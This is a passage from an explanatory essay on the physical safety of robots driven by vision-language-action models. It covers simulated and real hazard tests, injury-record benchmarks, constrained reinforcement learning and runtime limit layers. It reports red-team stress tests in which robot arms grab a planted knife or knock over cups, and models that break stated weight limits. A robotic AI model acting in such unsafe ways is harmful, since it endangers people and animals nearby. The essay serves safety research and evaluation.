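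Simulations differ most from reality where safety depends most on their accuracy. The video generator simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Each video lasted eight seconds, so a clip of the robot putting the pan down might have ended before the cat jumped. A search also can't find the burn unless a person or a machine suggests adding a cat.

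Tests with real hazards avoid some of these problems. *RedVLA* (2026) reports tests in which real robot arms succeeded at three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's way. The robots grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. They had apparently learned nothing about the hazards. The researchers used data from their search for such failures to train a guardrail that detects unsafe behaviour and intervenes.

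Nobody can ethically collect real examples of robots injuring people. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead edited hazards into recordings of real robots and generated video of what might follow. Their dataset has 12,000 training clips and 1,200 test clips in six categories of harm. A model can learn from these clips to refuse a dangerous instruction before the robot moves. Whether it also learns what real accidents look like depends on how realistic the generated ones are.

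### Learning from injuries to people

Hospitals already have records of what hurts people at home. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a set of safety questions based on 338,265 cases that US emergency departments recorded in 2023. A language model turned the cases into scenarios and questions, some from the injured person's point of view and some from a bystander's. A model also made the questions harder by adding a detail that reversed the right answer.

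*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hospital records for a newer benchmark. One scenario comes from the case of a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time. This supports the hopeful view, because it shows that models can recognise many dangers without having caused any harm.

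The models did worse on questions closer to what a robot has to do. The best model scored 74% at judging how an action would change the risk. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. In another test, each model was given a rule about a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum weight, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on just 200 examples, a Google robotics model broke it less often than any of the others. Newer models may do much better, but a model that answers correctly about a picture still has to apply the same knowledge while carrying out a task such as cooking.

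Hospital records also have gaps. They include burns to children but not to cats, and they describe accidents that people cause. A person carrying a hot pan across a room usually hears a child coming, so the records may contain little information about the mistakes of a machine that doesn't hear the child.

### Training with a limit on harm

Once engineers can measure a danger in simulation, they can train a robot to avoid it. A common method gives the robot separate scores for success and for each kind of harm. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains, a system called SafeVLA learns to maximise

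E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ,ₜ] ≤ dⱼ for every kind of harm j.

Here r is the reward at each step, c measures the severity of a harm, γ gives later steps less weight, and d is the amount of each harm the engineers will accept. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea inside a video model that predicts progress and the risk of collision, so the robot can make its training mistakes in predicted video rather than in the real world.

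The limit applies to an average. If the engineers accept one injury per 10,000 chores, a fleet that does 40,000 chores a day could injure four people every day and still stay within the limit, and those injuries could all happen in a few dangerous homes.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to prevent more of the remaining harm by estimating whether the robot can still escape danger. A car heading for a wall, for example, has to brake while it still has room to stop. The robot pursues its task as usual while it can still escape, and concentrates on recovering when it is close to losing that ability. Across five benchmarks, this reduced total harm by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. But the safety scores used in training come from vision-language models. Such models often missed contact behind the robot's body, and the robot won't learn to avoid a danger they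 miss.

These methods influence what the robot tends to do, but they don't guarantee what it will do in a particular kitchen. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes reinforcement-based safety training for this and proposes an extra layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot works. This layer can stop a movement even when the policy has high confidence in it, but only if somebody has written the right limit and the sensors can detect that the robot is about to cross it. For example, a rule that keeps the gripper 20 cm away from any animal would have let the robot put the pan near the edge and turn away to lay the table.
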